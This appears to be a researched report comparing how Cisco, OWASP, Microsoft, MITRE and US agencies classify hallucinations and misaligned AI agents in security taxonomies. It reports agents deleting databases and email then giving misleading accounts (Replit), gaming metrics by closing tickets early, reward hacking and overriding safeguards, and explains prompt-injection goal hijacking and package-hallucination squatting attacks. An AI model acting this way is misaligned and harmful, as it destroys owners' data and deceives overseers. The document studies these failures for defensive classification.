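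Other uses of the taxonomy work less well for such failures. Cisco suggests that companies set priorities by asking which adversarial goals threaten them most, and that they consult reports of recent attacks. If the hospital's greatest danger is a summary that omits an allergy, the hospital will have no adversary to assess and no attack reports to read, so it could easily rank this danger too low. An investigator would also need to find out which records the model used and whether a doctor checked the result, rather than look for a technique and a procedure.

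Cisco could fix much of this by calling objective 15 an outcome and asking analysts to record separately whether the cause was an attack, an accident or unknown. The word "inaccurate" in the objective's title already describes an outcome, since an attacker may want to deceive somebody but is unlikely to want inaccuracy for its own sake.

Misaligned agents fit the framework worse than hallucinations do. The only entry with "rogue agent" in its name is "Rogue Agent Introduction", a form of agent injection under the objective of compromising communications. The wording implies that somebody introduces a hostile agent from outside. The nearest entry for the agent that deleted a year of email may be unsafe execution on a system, browser or file, but the framework lists this under the exploitation of tools. The appendix has no entry specifically for an agent that does harm without outside interference.

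Cisco's framework had no entry for an agent that takes unexpected actions, even though its definition of AI security includes accountability for such systems. The coalition had such an entry despite its narrower scope. Chang and colleagues planned to add a separate taxonomy for agents soon after the report.

### Cisco's position and the lines each document draws

Cisco took part in both efforts, which was possible because the coalition's charter limits what members do together, not what they publish alone. One of the two workstream leads and two of the ten editors named in the coalition's incident guide work for Cisco. The guide appeared about two months before Cisco's framework. In February 2026, Cisco also donated Project CodeGuard, its project for securing AI-generated code, to the coalition.

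Cisco sells both security and safety products, including filters against prompt injection and toxic output. Some entries in its earlier taxonomy read like descriptions of such filters. The entry on prompt injection gives its aim as preventing injection attempts in exchanges with a model. A taxonomy that joins safety to security suits Cisco's business, and a buyer who used the report's comparison table as a checklist would be drawn towards Cisco. This is a reason to check the table, but it doesn't refute the argument that attackers combine the two. The coalition's members also benefit from their choice of scope, because excluding content safety lets them avoid common rules on what their own models may say.

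The charter applies the tests of cause and object together, but Cisco draws different lines for different purposes. It defines security mainly by object, as the protection of AI systems. In its list of objectives, it tries to draw the line by cause. Its choice of content types comes closer to a line by remedy, although the remedy is a filter that blocks bad output rather than a patch that removes a discrete flaw.

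A company could use both sets of guidance for the slur in the parcel chat. Cisco's framework would give it a precise label for the content and a reason to test the chatbot's filters. The coalition's guide would give it an incident type, "Abuse Generation", and general containment steps, but would not provide a playbook or address whether the word was hateful.

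## Hallucination in the OWASP list of risks for language model applications

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation. Its best-known publication is the Top 10, a ranked list of security risks in web applications. In 2023 it released a similar list for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind most chatbots. Each entry describes a risk, gives scenarios and recommends countermeasures. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, security teams use the list as a checklist.

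Unlike the Coalition for Secure AI, OWASP has included false output in its list from the start. But it has defined the problem differently in each of the list's three editions, and the definitions differ on who is at fault.

### From "Overreliance" to "Misinformation"

OWASP's 2023 list placed false output ninth, under the name "Overreliance". The entry, *LLM09*, covered cases where a model presented wrong information in an authoritative manner and people or systems trusted it "without oversight or confirmation". A false answer that people checked and rejected would not have counted. OWASP's first example was an application whose designers had left out proper checks, so wrong information reached the user and misled her. The text is therefore fairer to users than the name, which seems to blame them.

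Two of the entry's four "attack scenarios" involved no attacker. In one, a model unintentionally plagiarised text, which need not have been false. In the other, programmers accepted a model's suggestions and ended up with insecure default settings.

In 2025, OWASP kept the entry in ninth place but renamed it from Overreliance to Misinformation. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* defines the failure as false or misleading information that appears credible, and calls it a "core vulnerability" for applications that rely on these models. It treats overreliance as "a related issue" that makes the consequences worse. Under this wording, a chatbot that produces plausible falsehoods has the vulnerability even if its users catch every one. OWASP also names causes other than hallucination, such as biased training data and incomplete information.

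In one of the 2025 scenarios, a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure it is accurate enough. Patients are harmed and successfully sue. OWASP calls this a "safety and security breakdown" that did not require a malicious attacker. The harm to patients clearly makes it a safety breakdown, but OWASP doesn't explain why it is also a security breakdown, and the scenario again appears under the heading of attacks.

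The advice changed less than the name. Both editions recommend checking output against trusted sources, validating it automatically, improving the model and warning users about its limits. In 2025 OWASP added staff training and retrieval-augmented generation, in which the application looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. Apart from the advice on secure coding, most of these recommendations are ordinary editorial or quality-control practice.

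### The 2026 definition

The third edition, dated 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026), moved Misinformation up to seventh place and changed its definition again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises the new definition as a model producing incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading information that seems credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action.

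This brings back part of the 2023 idea, that a falsehood matters because of what it may cause somebody to do. The difference is that software may now rely on the falsehood. In Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project's leaders call misinformation a "system-level failure" because model output now starts other tools, generates code and authorises actions.

Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly concludes that a parcel is lost and issues a refund. An on-screen warning that the chatbot can make mistakes would not help, because the customer has not trusted anything false. The application should have checked the carrier's records before issuing the refund. *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the training company SecureFlag whose only listed reference is the OWASP list, recommends this kind of check before any refund, deletion or change of permissions. Security engineers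 already build such checks for other reasons, but the advice in earlier editions of the OWASP list overlapped much less with their existing work.

SecureFlag also separates misinformation from its causes. If a hidden instruction or poisoned data leads a model to give a false answer, it classifies the cause as prompt injection or data poisoning and the resulting failure as misinformation. The hospital's false patient summary would be labeled only as misinformation if the model had simply made a mistake, but as both prompt injection and misinformation if a stranger had planted an instruction in a scanned letter.

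OWASP seems to view the entry similarly. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), a post on a French-language security blog, describes a three-ring diagram from the new edition. Attacks enter at the outer ring, through prompt injection, the supply chain or poisoned data. Weaknesses in the middle ring, such as giving a model too much power to act, amplify them. The three final impacts at the centre are stolen data, exhausted resources and misinformation.

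OWASP treats hallucination as an outcome, which avoids the problem of Cisco's taxonomy listing it as a variant of an attacker's method. But the diagram still shows an attack moving inwards from the edge, while an ordinary hallucination starts at the centre. The medical chatbot from the 2025 edition would therefore be hard to show on it.

### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

OWASP based the earlier rankings on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. For 2026 it also collected records of 7,714 incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the project built classifiers to read the records and found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. OWASP's announcement mentions only "thousands" of incidents and gives no weights, but several trade publications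 report the same weights from the document.

The project's leaders gave the vote more weight than the data because they did not want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement. They gave the data a quarter of the weight, which they considered enough to move an entry by a tier when the data and the vote disagreed sharply.

The vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by Invicti, a company that sells security testing. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents. Prompt injection won the vote, as it had for the previous editions, but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. The two rankings were close for the disclosure of sensitive information, which stayed second, and for excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third.

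OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", in which companies work hard to block these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if the attacks were rare. The way incidents are labeled could also lower the count. If an attacker uses an injection to steal customer records, whoever sorts the incident may label it as theft rather than prompt injection.

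The published weights do not fully explain why prompt injection stayed first. If OWASP had used them to average the two sets of ranks, an entry that came first in the vote and eleventh in the incidents would have scored 3.5 (three quarters of 1 plus a quarter of 11). An entry that came second in both would have scored 2 and ranked higher. Presumably OWASP combined scores instead of ranks, and prompt injection won the vote by a wide margin.

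Help Net Security reports that OWASP drew its incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. A vulnerability database mostly records discrete flaws in software, so a chatbot that misquotes a refund policy would rarely appear in it. A database of AI harms would include that case whether or not anybody had attacked the chatbot. Many of the misinformation incidents probably came from the database of harms. If so, misinformation's high rank partly reflects an earlier decision to count harms without an attacker as evidence for a security list.

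The record also doesn't show how much each incident cost, because it only counts them. Mend.io, which sells tools for checking code, claims in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the most expensive failures are the ones with no attacker. The reported figures support only the weaker claim that false output appears in the record more often than the voters expected. Mend.io is more convincing when it explains the voters' mistake by saying that people who spend their days on injection, leaks and poisoning tend to think of risk as something an attacker causes.

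### When an attacker exploits the falsehood

OWASP's examples show three ways false output might become a security matter. The clearest is an attack that exploits a hallucination.

Programmers usually install some packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public registries where almost anyone can publish. A model that writes code will sometimes recommend a package that does not exist. Usually the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But an attacker can ask the same model common questions, note which invented names keep coming up, and publish malicious packages under those names. A programmer who then follows the model's advice installs the attacker's code. OWASP included a version of this attack in 2023 and described the attacker's preparations in more detail in 2025.

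In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models invent package names that such an attacker could exploit. They had 16 models generate 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples, and checked whether the recommended packages existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open-source models did not exist. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

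An attacker also needs to predict which invented names will come up again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The models repeated 43% of the invented names in all ten runs and never repeated 39%. An attacker could therefore find predictable names by running a prompt several times and keeping the ones that recur.

Spracklen and colleagues showed that the opportunity existed by counting recommendations, but they did not measure how many programmers would have installed the packages. The models they tested are now old, so the percentages may be quite different for the coding assistants of 2026.

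Few people would deny that publishing a malicious package under a name a model invented is a security problem. An adversary causes the harm, and the harm is to a computer system, although that system is the programmer's and not the model. A registry can remove a malicious package once somebody reports it, and a company can restrict its programmers to approved packages, but neither measure stops the model from inventing more names.

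Attackers can also cause the falsehood themselves. In one of the 2023 scenarios, someone feeds misleading information to a news organisation's model, which then spreads it to readers. SecureFlag warns of ordinary-looking claims written to make a model assert something untrue. For example, a customer might tell a shop's chatbot that an employee had already approved her refund. This could work without any instructions to the chatbot, as long as the application treated her statement as fact.

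### When the output leaves software insecure

The second route begins without an attack. For example, a programmer asks for code that lets customers upload photographs. The model's code works, but it also lets strangers upload programs, and the programmer doesn't notice. The falsehood, if there is one, is the implied assurance that the code is fit for use. OWASP's examples include insecure default settings and third-party libraries with known weaknesses.

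Most vulnerabilities in ordinary software come from honest mistakes by programmers, and security teams have always treated these as their responsibility because an attacker could use them later. The same should apply when a model makes the mistake, even if no attacker caused it. If the flaw is in the code, engineers can also report, reproduce and fix it like any other.

Insecure code belongs less clearly under misinformation. The code for uploading photographs does what the programmer asked and contains no false statement. OWASP may have put insecure code there because both failures arise when someone accepts a fluent answer without checking it. That explanation fits the category's old name, "Overreliance", better than the new name, "Misinformation".

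False reports about software are a related case. Invicti imagines an assistant that reviews a company's code, invents a critical vulnerability and files an urgent ticket. An engineer then spends three hours looking for the flaw. The code is no less secure than before, but the assistant did its security work badly, and the engineer could have spent those hours on a real vulnerability.

### When somebody simply relies on it

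The third route needs neither an attacker nor a weakness that one could use. OWASP's main real example is Air Canada's chatbot.

Jake Moffatt wanted to book flights after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to another page on the website, which explained that the airline did not give the reduction for travel that had already taken place. Moffatt applied after he flew, and the airline refused.

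He took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

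OWASP writes that Air Canada's chatbot misinformed "travelers" and that this led to "operational disruptions", which makes the case sound more like a security incident than it was. The dispute was about one passenger's refund. The error may not have been a hallucination, since somebody may have typed an outdated rule into a script. Moffatt, the passenger, consulted the chatbot in the month when OpenAI first released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

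### Whether reliance alone belongs on a security list

The Air Canada case supports the view that this third route is a matter of quality or liability. The tribunal did not need a concept of security to decide it. It asked whether the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had met it, and would presumably have asked the same if an employee had misread the fare rules. Nobody broke into a system or took any data. Putting the case on a security list doesn't show who should have prevented the error, and the people who knew the correct answer were those in charge of fares.

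Including hallucination in a list of ten can also take time away from other risks. A team with a month for security work may spend some of it measuring how often a chatbot is wrong, and have less time to check the permissions that would let a thief empty a database. The 2026 vote suggests that many practitioners would set their priorities that way. If every harmful mistake by an application is a security risk, it is hard to say why OWASP's other lists should leave out an online shop's wrong prices or a map's missing bridge.

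Supporters of including misinformation on the list can reply that an application security list should cover whatever makes an application unsafe to rely on. A wrong diagnosis from a chatbot can harm a patient even if nobody has attacked the system. Language models also differ from older software because they produce plausible errors in normal operation. Developers cannot correct every false sentence in advance, as they could correct a wrong price in a database, so they have to design the application on the assumption that some will get through.

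In OWASP's announcement, Wilson recommends that security engineers expect AI to make mistakes and be tricked, and set firm limits on its access and powers. They are used to designing systems this way. Limiting refunds or denying an email agent permission to delete messages protects against both attacks and mistakes, so building a separate control for each would waste effort.

This is a good argument when false output triggers an action, the case OWASP emphasised in 2026, but a weaker one when a person reads and believes a false statement. OWASP refers readers to its separate list for agents once a model has tools, memory and consequences of its own. The chatbot that misinformed Moffatt needed only permission to answer questions, which an airline can hardly withdraw without switching the chatbot off. The remaining controls are accurate source documents, a check of the answer against them,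 and somebody who knows the fare rules.

NIST's Generative AI Profile, by contrast, connects confabulation with validity and safety but not with security. An appendix to the 2026 edition of the OWASP list matches all ten risks to nine other frameworks, including the NIST profile. A company can use it to find the NIST risk that corresponds to Misinformation, but OWASP treats that risk as a security matter and NIST does not.

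There is still a practical reason to keep the entry. A small retailer may review a new chatbot only for security before launch, and a reviewer who follows the OWASP list will at least ask what happens when the chatbot invents a refund policy. The reviewer can then insist on testing the answers, but someone from customer service will have to do it.

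## Harmful agents without an attacker in security taxonomies

OWASP (2025) published a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 9 December 2025 after work with more than 100 experts. Its entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, after the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group behind the list. Most entries describe what an attacker might do to an agent, such as changing its goal or planting false material in its memory. ASI10, "Rogue Agents", is the entry most likely to cover an agent that does harm without being attacked.

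### The meaning of "Rogue Agents"

Published explanations of ASI10 contradict each other. Auth0's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications Lessons*, a guide from a company that sells login software, mentions only compromised agents. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI10 Rogue Agents*, however, says that a rogue agent need not be malicious and may be doing what its incentives encourage rather than what its operator wanted. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a research paper, shortens the entry to "rogue agent misalignment". The agent that emptied its owner's inbox would fall outside ASI10 by Auth0's explanation but would be a typical case by Zealynx's.

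Some of the confusion comes from OWASP's wording. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by the person who chaired the OWASP list, describes the entry ASI10 in two ways. The overview slide, labelled "Release Candidate", refers to "compromised or malicious agents", while the slide on ASI10 alone describes an agent that "becomes misaligned or compromised". *Rogue agents*, a training lesson from Snyk, which sells code-checking tools, defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised AI agents that deviate from their intended function or authorized scope". Read alone, that definition seems to require an attacker, or at least bad intent.

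ASI10 seems to also cover agents that diverge from their purpose without being attacked, since neither Snyk nor PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* makes an attack a condition. Both explain that the entry concerns the loss of "behavioral integrity" once an agent starts to diverge, not the intrusion that may have caused it.

OWASP's example also supports the wider meaning. In the launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) connect ASI10 with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". They cite an accident at Replit, a company whose AI agent writes and runs code. Sotiropoulos mentions no attacker in his account, in which the agent made up a maintenance task, deleted a production database (the live data of a working service) and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*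 lists an agent that deletes backups to cut costs, alongside one that keeps sending out stolen data after a single prompt injection.

ASI10 therefore covers any agent that acts harmfully outside its purpose or authority, whatever the cause, including both compromised and misaligned agents. "Malicious" is a poor word for misaligned agents, since the cost-cutting agent may have aimed only to cut costs.

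Some who apply the list read ASI10 differently. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Jha and colleagues (2026) put it out of scope for coding agents that run on a single system, because they take it to require an agent that operates undetected across an environment, although the agent at Replit was a coding agent. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a catalogue of agent failures, broadens the entry. Its rule for ASI10 includes "adversary-operated agent use", so a criminal's agent would qualify even if it did everything the criminal asked. A count of ASI10 cases under that rule can't show how often agents misbehave on their own.

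### The boundary with goal hijacking

ASI01, "Agent Goal Hijack", covers cases where an attacker steers an agent towards the attacker's objectives. In Sotiropoulos's example, a stranger sends a company an email with a hidden instruction. When an employee later asks Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, to summarise the thread, Copilot sends earlier messages and attachments outside the company.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) turns ASI01 into a rule that an auditor can apply to an agent's records. For the rule to apply, the agent's goal must have departed from the user's original request, and its later decisions must have followed from the new goal. The auditor must also be able to trace the new goal to an untrusted outside input, poisoned memory or an unauthenticated message from another agent.

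If the inbox agent's only instruction was its owner's request to tidy up, it does not meet the second condition, and its case would go under ASI10. Sotiropoulos gives a similar example under ASI02, "Tool Misuse & Exploitation", in which an attacker tricks an agent that can "clean old items" into treating valid records as old and deleting them. The owner loses the data in both cases, but the category depends on why the agent treated the data as disposable.

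The entries do not always differ in cause, because an agent can go rogue after an attack. Snyk describes a fictional agent, Indexer, that reads documents from approved sources and updates a company's search index. It comes across what looks like an internal memo, which recommends broader coverage and says the documents people open most are the most valuable. Indexer starts following links to documents outside the approved sources. It also ranks security advisories low because few people open them, and a compliance review then misses a known vulnerability. Investigators find no exploit, malicious code or breach of policy.

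In Snyk's story, the memo is poisoned, but Indexer would have changed in the same way if a well-meaning colleague had written the same memo. Whether ASI01 applies would depend on the memo's origin, which investigators might never establish. Defining ASI10 by conduct has the practical advantage that they could apply it in either case.

Analysts can also assign several codes to one incident. The registry assigns 964 codes to 451 incidents, and 350 of the incidents have more than one. Like ASI10, ASI08 ("Cascading Failures") can apply without an attacker. It covers a fault that spreads from one agent to others. In a hypothetical example from Sotiropoulos, a security agent mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack, and other agents trust its alert and shut down parts of the network. The first agent may have hallucinated the attack, or somebody may have planted the alert.

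### Microsoft's safety and security labels

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) labels each failure mode as safety or security, and as novel or existing, whereas OWASP puts everything in one list. Security failures cause a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the agentic system. Safety failures affect the responsible use of AI and often harm users or society.

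Agent compromise and memory poisoning are security problems, in which an attacker changes how the agent behaves by taking control of it or corrupting its memory. Safety problems include an agent that gives some users worse service than others without being told to, and an agent that puts its assigned goal ahead of its users' safety.

The rule does not clearly classify that last mode. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to keep its records system from running out of space, and the agent deletes old patient files. The failure matches the safety mode because the agent put its goal ahead of the patients' safety. But it also fits Microsoft's definition of a security failure, because the files are no longer available and the definition does not require an attacker. An analyst could defend either label, since the definition separates security from safety mainly by what is harmed, while the name of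 the mode describes the agent's priorities.

Microsoft and OWASP also use "rogue" for different problems. *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), a press article on Microsoft's taxonomy, describes "rogue agents" as agents that somebody injects into a system, which is close to Cisco's use of the term.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven failure modes in June 2026, nearly all of which involve an adversary. They include tampered plugins, compromised agents that lie about their permissions, and images with hidden instructions for agents that operate a computer screen. Microsoft also separated goal hijacking from agent compromise, because an attacker can redirect an agent's goal without fully taking over the agent. Goal hijacking requires adversarial instructions, so it would not include an agent that arrived at a harmful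 goal by itself.

The seventh addition, the disclosure of an agent's tools and internal design, can happen when an ordinary user asks about them. Microsoft included it because attackers can use what they learn.

This emphasis probably arose because Microsoft based the update on twelve months of its red team's attacks on agents already in use. A red team will mostly find attacks, and its results are weak evidence of how often agents fail when nobody interferes.

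Two leaders of Microsoft's red team, Pete Bryan and Dan Jones, sat on the expert board that reviewed the OWASP list, so ignorance of OWASP's approach can't explain the difference. In Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, Bryan says he welcomed the chance to help shape the list.

### Catalogues of attackers' tactics

Misaligned agents are hardest to place in catalogues that follow an adversary's progress through a system. The best-known catalogue of this kind for AI is ATLAS, from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATLAS groups attacks by tactics, which are the adversary's aims at each stage, such as gaining access or stealing data, and by techniques, which are the methods used to achieve those aims.

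The agent at Replit had access from the start and was not trying to steal anything, so an analyst could record the deleted database as damage but would have nothing to enter for the adversary's earlier aims. The security company Trend Micro noticed the general problem in 2024. Its *Rogue AI Part 1* divides rogue AI into malicious systems that attackers install, subverted systems, and accidental ones that result from human error or the limits of the technology. *Rogue AI Part 4* adds that accidental risk often comes from a weakness rather than an ATLAS technique or an OWASP vulnerability. The remark about OWASP has been less true since ASI10 appeared.

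An agent that breaks into something is easier to describe in an attacker's terms. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports what it calls Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, which began when a man asked his AI assistant for a place in a sold-out fitness class. Some of the assistant's actions might well match known techniques. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote that a practitioner would recognise every move in another AI intrusion. But an analyst using the catalogue would still look for an adversary's goal, when the only person involved wanted a place in the class.

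Trend Micro prefers risk catalogues that separately record whether a human or an AI caused an event, whether it was accidental or deliberate, and at what stage it occurred. With those fields, an analyst could record the techniques in the Australian case without inventing an attacker.

### The comparison with malicious insiders

An insider threat comes from an employee or contractor who misuses access that the organisation provided. Sotiropoulos recommends treating odd behaviour by agents like an insider threat, and Snyk calls rogue agents "AI insider threats at machine speed". A resentful employee and a misaligned agent both have valid credentials, so neither needs to break in, and both can do great damage without exceeding their permissions. This similarity is the main reason to put misaligned agents on a security list.

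Many of the same controls work against harmful agents whether or not an attacker is involved. Velida's *Preventing Rogue AI Agents* quotes OWASP's advice for ASI10: keep signed logs that nobody can alter, give agents only the access their task requires (least privilege), isolate them from one another, watch for abnormal actions, and be ready to revoke their credentials at once. A bank would take similar precautions against a dishonest employee.

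Velida, a programmer, applied the advice to an agent that answers questions about his health data. Its twelve tools are read-only, so it cannot use them to delete his records. He can also disable the agent's identity without stopping the rest of the application.

But Velida also worries that the model might change and consistently underestimate how many calories he eats. Read-only access would not prevent that. His logs would help only if somebody compared the agent's answers with the data, and an insider-threat team would not normally check calorie calculations.

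The comparison has other limits. Employers can interview clerks before hiring them and deter them with the prospect of dismissal or prison. Snyk notes that agents give none of the human cues that insider-threat detection usually relies on. A fault in a model may also affect every agent built on it, whereas one clerk's resentment usually doesn't spread to others. Still, a difference in intent is a weak reason to reject the comparison, because many insider-threat programmes also cover careless employees.

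### The case for exclusion

Security analysts usually begin with an adversary's goals and abilities, but harm from a misaligned agent may involve no adversary. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) describes a way of tracing an attack back to the point where harmful data entered an agent's program. Its threat model assumes indirect prompt injection or a second type of poisoning attack, and places insider threats outside the application. If an agent misunderstood its task, there is no such entry point to find. The subtitle of *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of the research, likewise limits its scope to "malicious attacks". Both works define their scope by the cause of harm, which lets them make precise claims about attacks.

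Another objection is that security teams will find no discrete flaw to fix in a misaligned agent. Snyk compares rogue agents with a 2012 accident at Knight Capital, a trading firm. A deployment error left one server running old code from 2003, and the firm's automated system lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Every trade was authorised, and nobody had attacked the firm. The comparison better supports excluding rogue agents from security taxonomies, because if this accident was a security failure, so is almost every expensive bug. Engineers could also find and remove the old code through ordinary software maintenance, whereas a misaligned agent may contain no equivalent code to remove.

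The remedy may instead be for the developer to change how it trains the model. *Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that override permissions and safeguards in order to finish a task. It links this behaviour to the heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for apparent success. If that is right, better access controls would contain the behaviour but not remove its cause. Security staff at a company that rents the model usually can't retrain it.

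These objections apply more to diagnosis and prevention than to containment. A company that deploys somebody else's model can do little more than limit what the agent can reach, record what it does and be ready to stop it. Because OWASP writes for people who build and run applications, it has good reason to include ASI10. MITRE, which catalogues attackers' methods, has equally good reason to leave out harmful agents that have no attacker behind them. But a company would be wrong to assume that its security team can solve every problem on the team's list.

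Zealynx gives the example of a customer support agent whose owner judges it by how many tickets it resolves. The agent learns to close tickets after giving partial answers. The security team could revoke its permission to close tickets, but the agent would still have an incentive to give partial answers until whoever runs customer support chose a better target.

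## Agent misbehaviour as a separate kind of incident in US guidance

A taxonomy helps an organisation prepare for failures. When one occurs, the organisation also has to classify the incident, because the type of incident determines who responds and which plan they follow. During 2026, US agencies developed a separate category for AI agents that break their operator's limits without being told to.

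The work goes back to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which gave NIST the task of bringing AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams, the people who investigate and contain cyberattacks. NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026. The event page described a new class of incidents in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk".

### The two categories proposed in May 2026

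Two NIST staff members opened the workshop with *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), slides that divided AI incidents into two categories. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", AI is the object, and an adversary compromises the security of an AI system. In an "AI-induced incident", AI is the subject, and its use or failure causes harm in some way other than a compromise of security.

The working definition of the first category comes from a playbook by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect US networks and infrastructure. The definition covers events that, without legal authority, endanger or are about to endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, another system that the AI enables or creates, or information stored on either. Examples include prompt injection, model theft, data poisoning and attacks on the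 cloud services that a model runs on.

CISA used a narrower definition of an incident for an exercise with AI companies. According to SecurityWeek, an incident also had to disrupt the system's behaviour enough to require intervention. A prompt injection that got one customer an undeserved discount might not meet that threshold.

Under the working definition, an AI-induced incident is one in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm. Raunak and Cihon classify hallucination, sycophancy and reward hacking as malfunctions. Sycophancy is flattering or agreeing with users to the point of encouraging delusions or self-harm. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well that its designers did not intend. The agent that emptied its owner's inbox made a similar mistake.

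Misuse is the other half of this category. The examples are a criminal who gets a model's help with a bioweapon, a state that runs cyberattacks through many accounts with an AI provider, and someone who uses one model's output to train an uncensored copy.

A hallucination counts as an incident only if it causes harm, so an invented court case that a colleague catches before the hearing would not qualify. Raunak and Cihon also suggested that NIST could limit the category to certain kinds of harm, such as harm to national security or public safety. That would exclude Air Canada's wrong answer about bereavement fares and probably most other hallucinations.

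Jailbreaks do not appear by name in either category. A jailbreak is an adversarial input, like prompt injection, but if the user wants help with a bioweapon, the result is listed as misuse. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026), who directs a public collection of reports called the AI Incident Database, proposed to the workshop that misuse be treated as a security matter wherever a model has guardrails. Under this rule, it is a security incident when a model hosted by a company fulfils a request it is not supposed to fulfil.

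Under McGregor's rule, jailbreaking a hosted chatbot to get it to answer a question is a security incident, while asking the same question of a downloaded model without safeguards is only misuse. The rule is easy to apply if the provider has written down what its model should refuse. But most providers forbid cyberattacks and weapons work, so the rule would also reclassify much of the misuse on Raunak and Cihon's list as security incidents.

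McGregor gave a commercial reason why companies may find security incidents easier to share than accidents. Companies already collaborate on security flaws, which improves everyone's products. Sharing records of accidents would improve products too, but those records can also become evidence in a product liability case.

The workshop heard some evidence that a list limited to attacks would miss many incidents. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) reported on an analysis of 169 AI incidents covered by the media between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which did not involve an attacker. Her organisation, In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, defines AI incidents to include both intentional and unintentional events. The sample predates ChatGPT and today's agents, and journalists may hear about discriminatory algorithms more often than stolen models, so the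 share could be quite different now.

Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, explained that CISA's definition covers an attack on an AI system, but not an attacker's use of AI to write better phishing emails. The company that receives the emails still has an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

### The definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices under the title "Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation". President Trump had signed an order on 29 September telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" in their reports, websites and other non-statutory documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the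 new term covers the same technologies as the old one. The title therefore does not refer to "superintelligence" in the usual sense of a hypothetical machine that surpasses humans at everything. The order is also why NIST's web page for the Cyber AI Profile uses "SI".

The agencies introduced the term "SI control incident". According to a summary of the practices by Frances M. Green, a lawyer, for the National Law Review, this is an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers only those that the operator imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

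The definition does not require harm or damage to data. The agencies' examples outside computing include an agent moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without authorisation.

The agencies compare the new term with the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident in section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code, which deals with federal information security. That definition has two parts. The first is almost the same as CISA's but applies to information and information systems generally. The second covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

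| Kind of incident | Role of the AI system | Is an adversary necessary? | Is harm necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incident (statute) | None necessary | No | No, danger to a system or a breach of policy is enough |
| AI cybersecurity incident (NIST, May 2026) | Target | Yes, by NIST's description | No, imminent danger to the system is enough |
| AI-induced incident (NIST, May 2026) | Source | No | Yes |
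| SI control incident (October 2026) | Source | No, and an adversary's instruction rules it out | No |

According to Green, a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, while a control incident originates from the AI system. The two overlap when an agent breaks into someone else's system. The overlap may be larger, because an agent that ignores its operator's security policy seems to meet the second part of the statutory definition even if it never touches an outside system.

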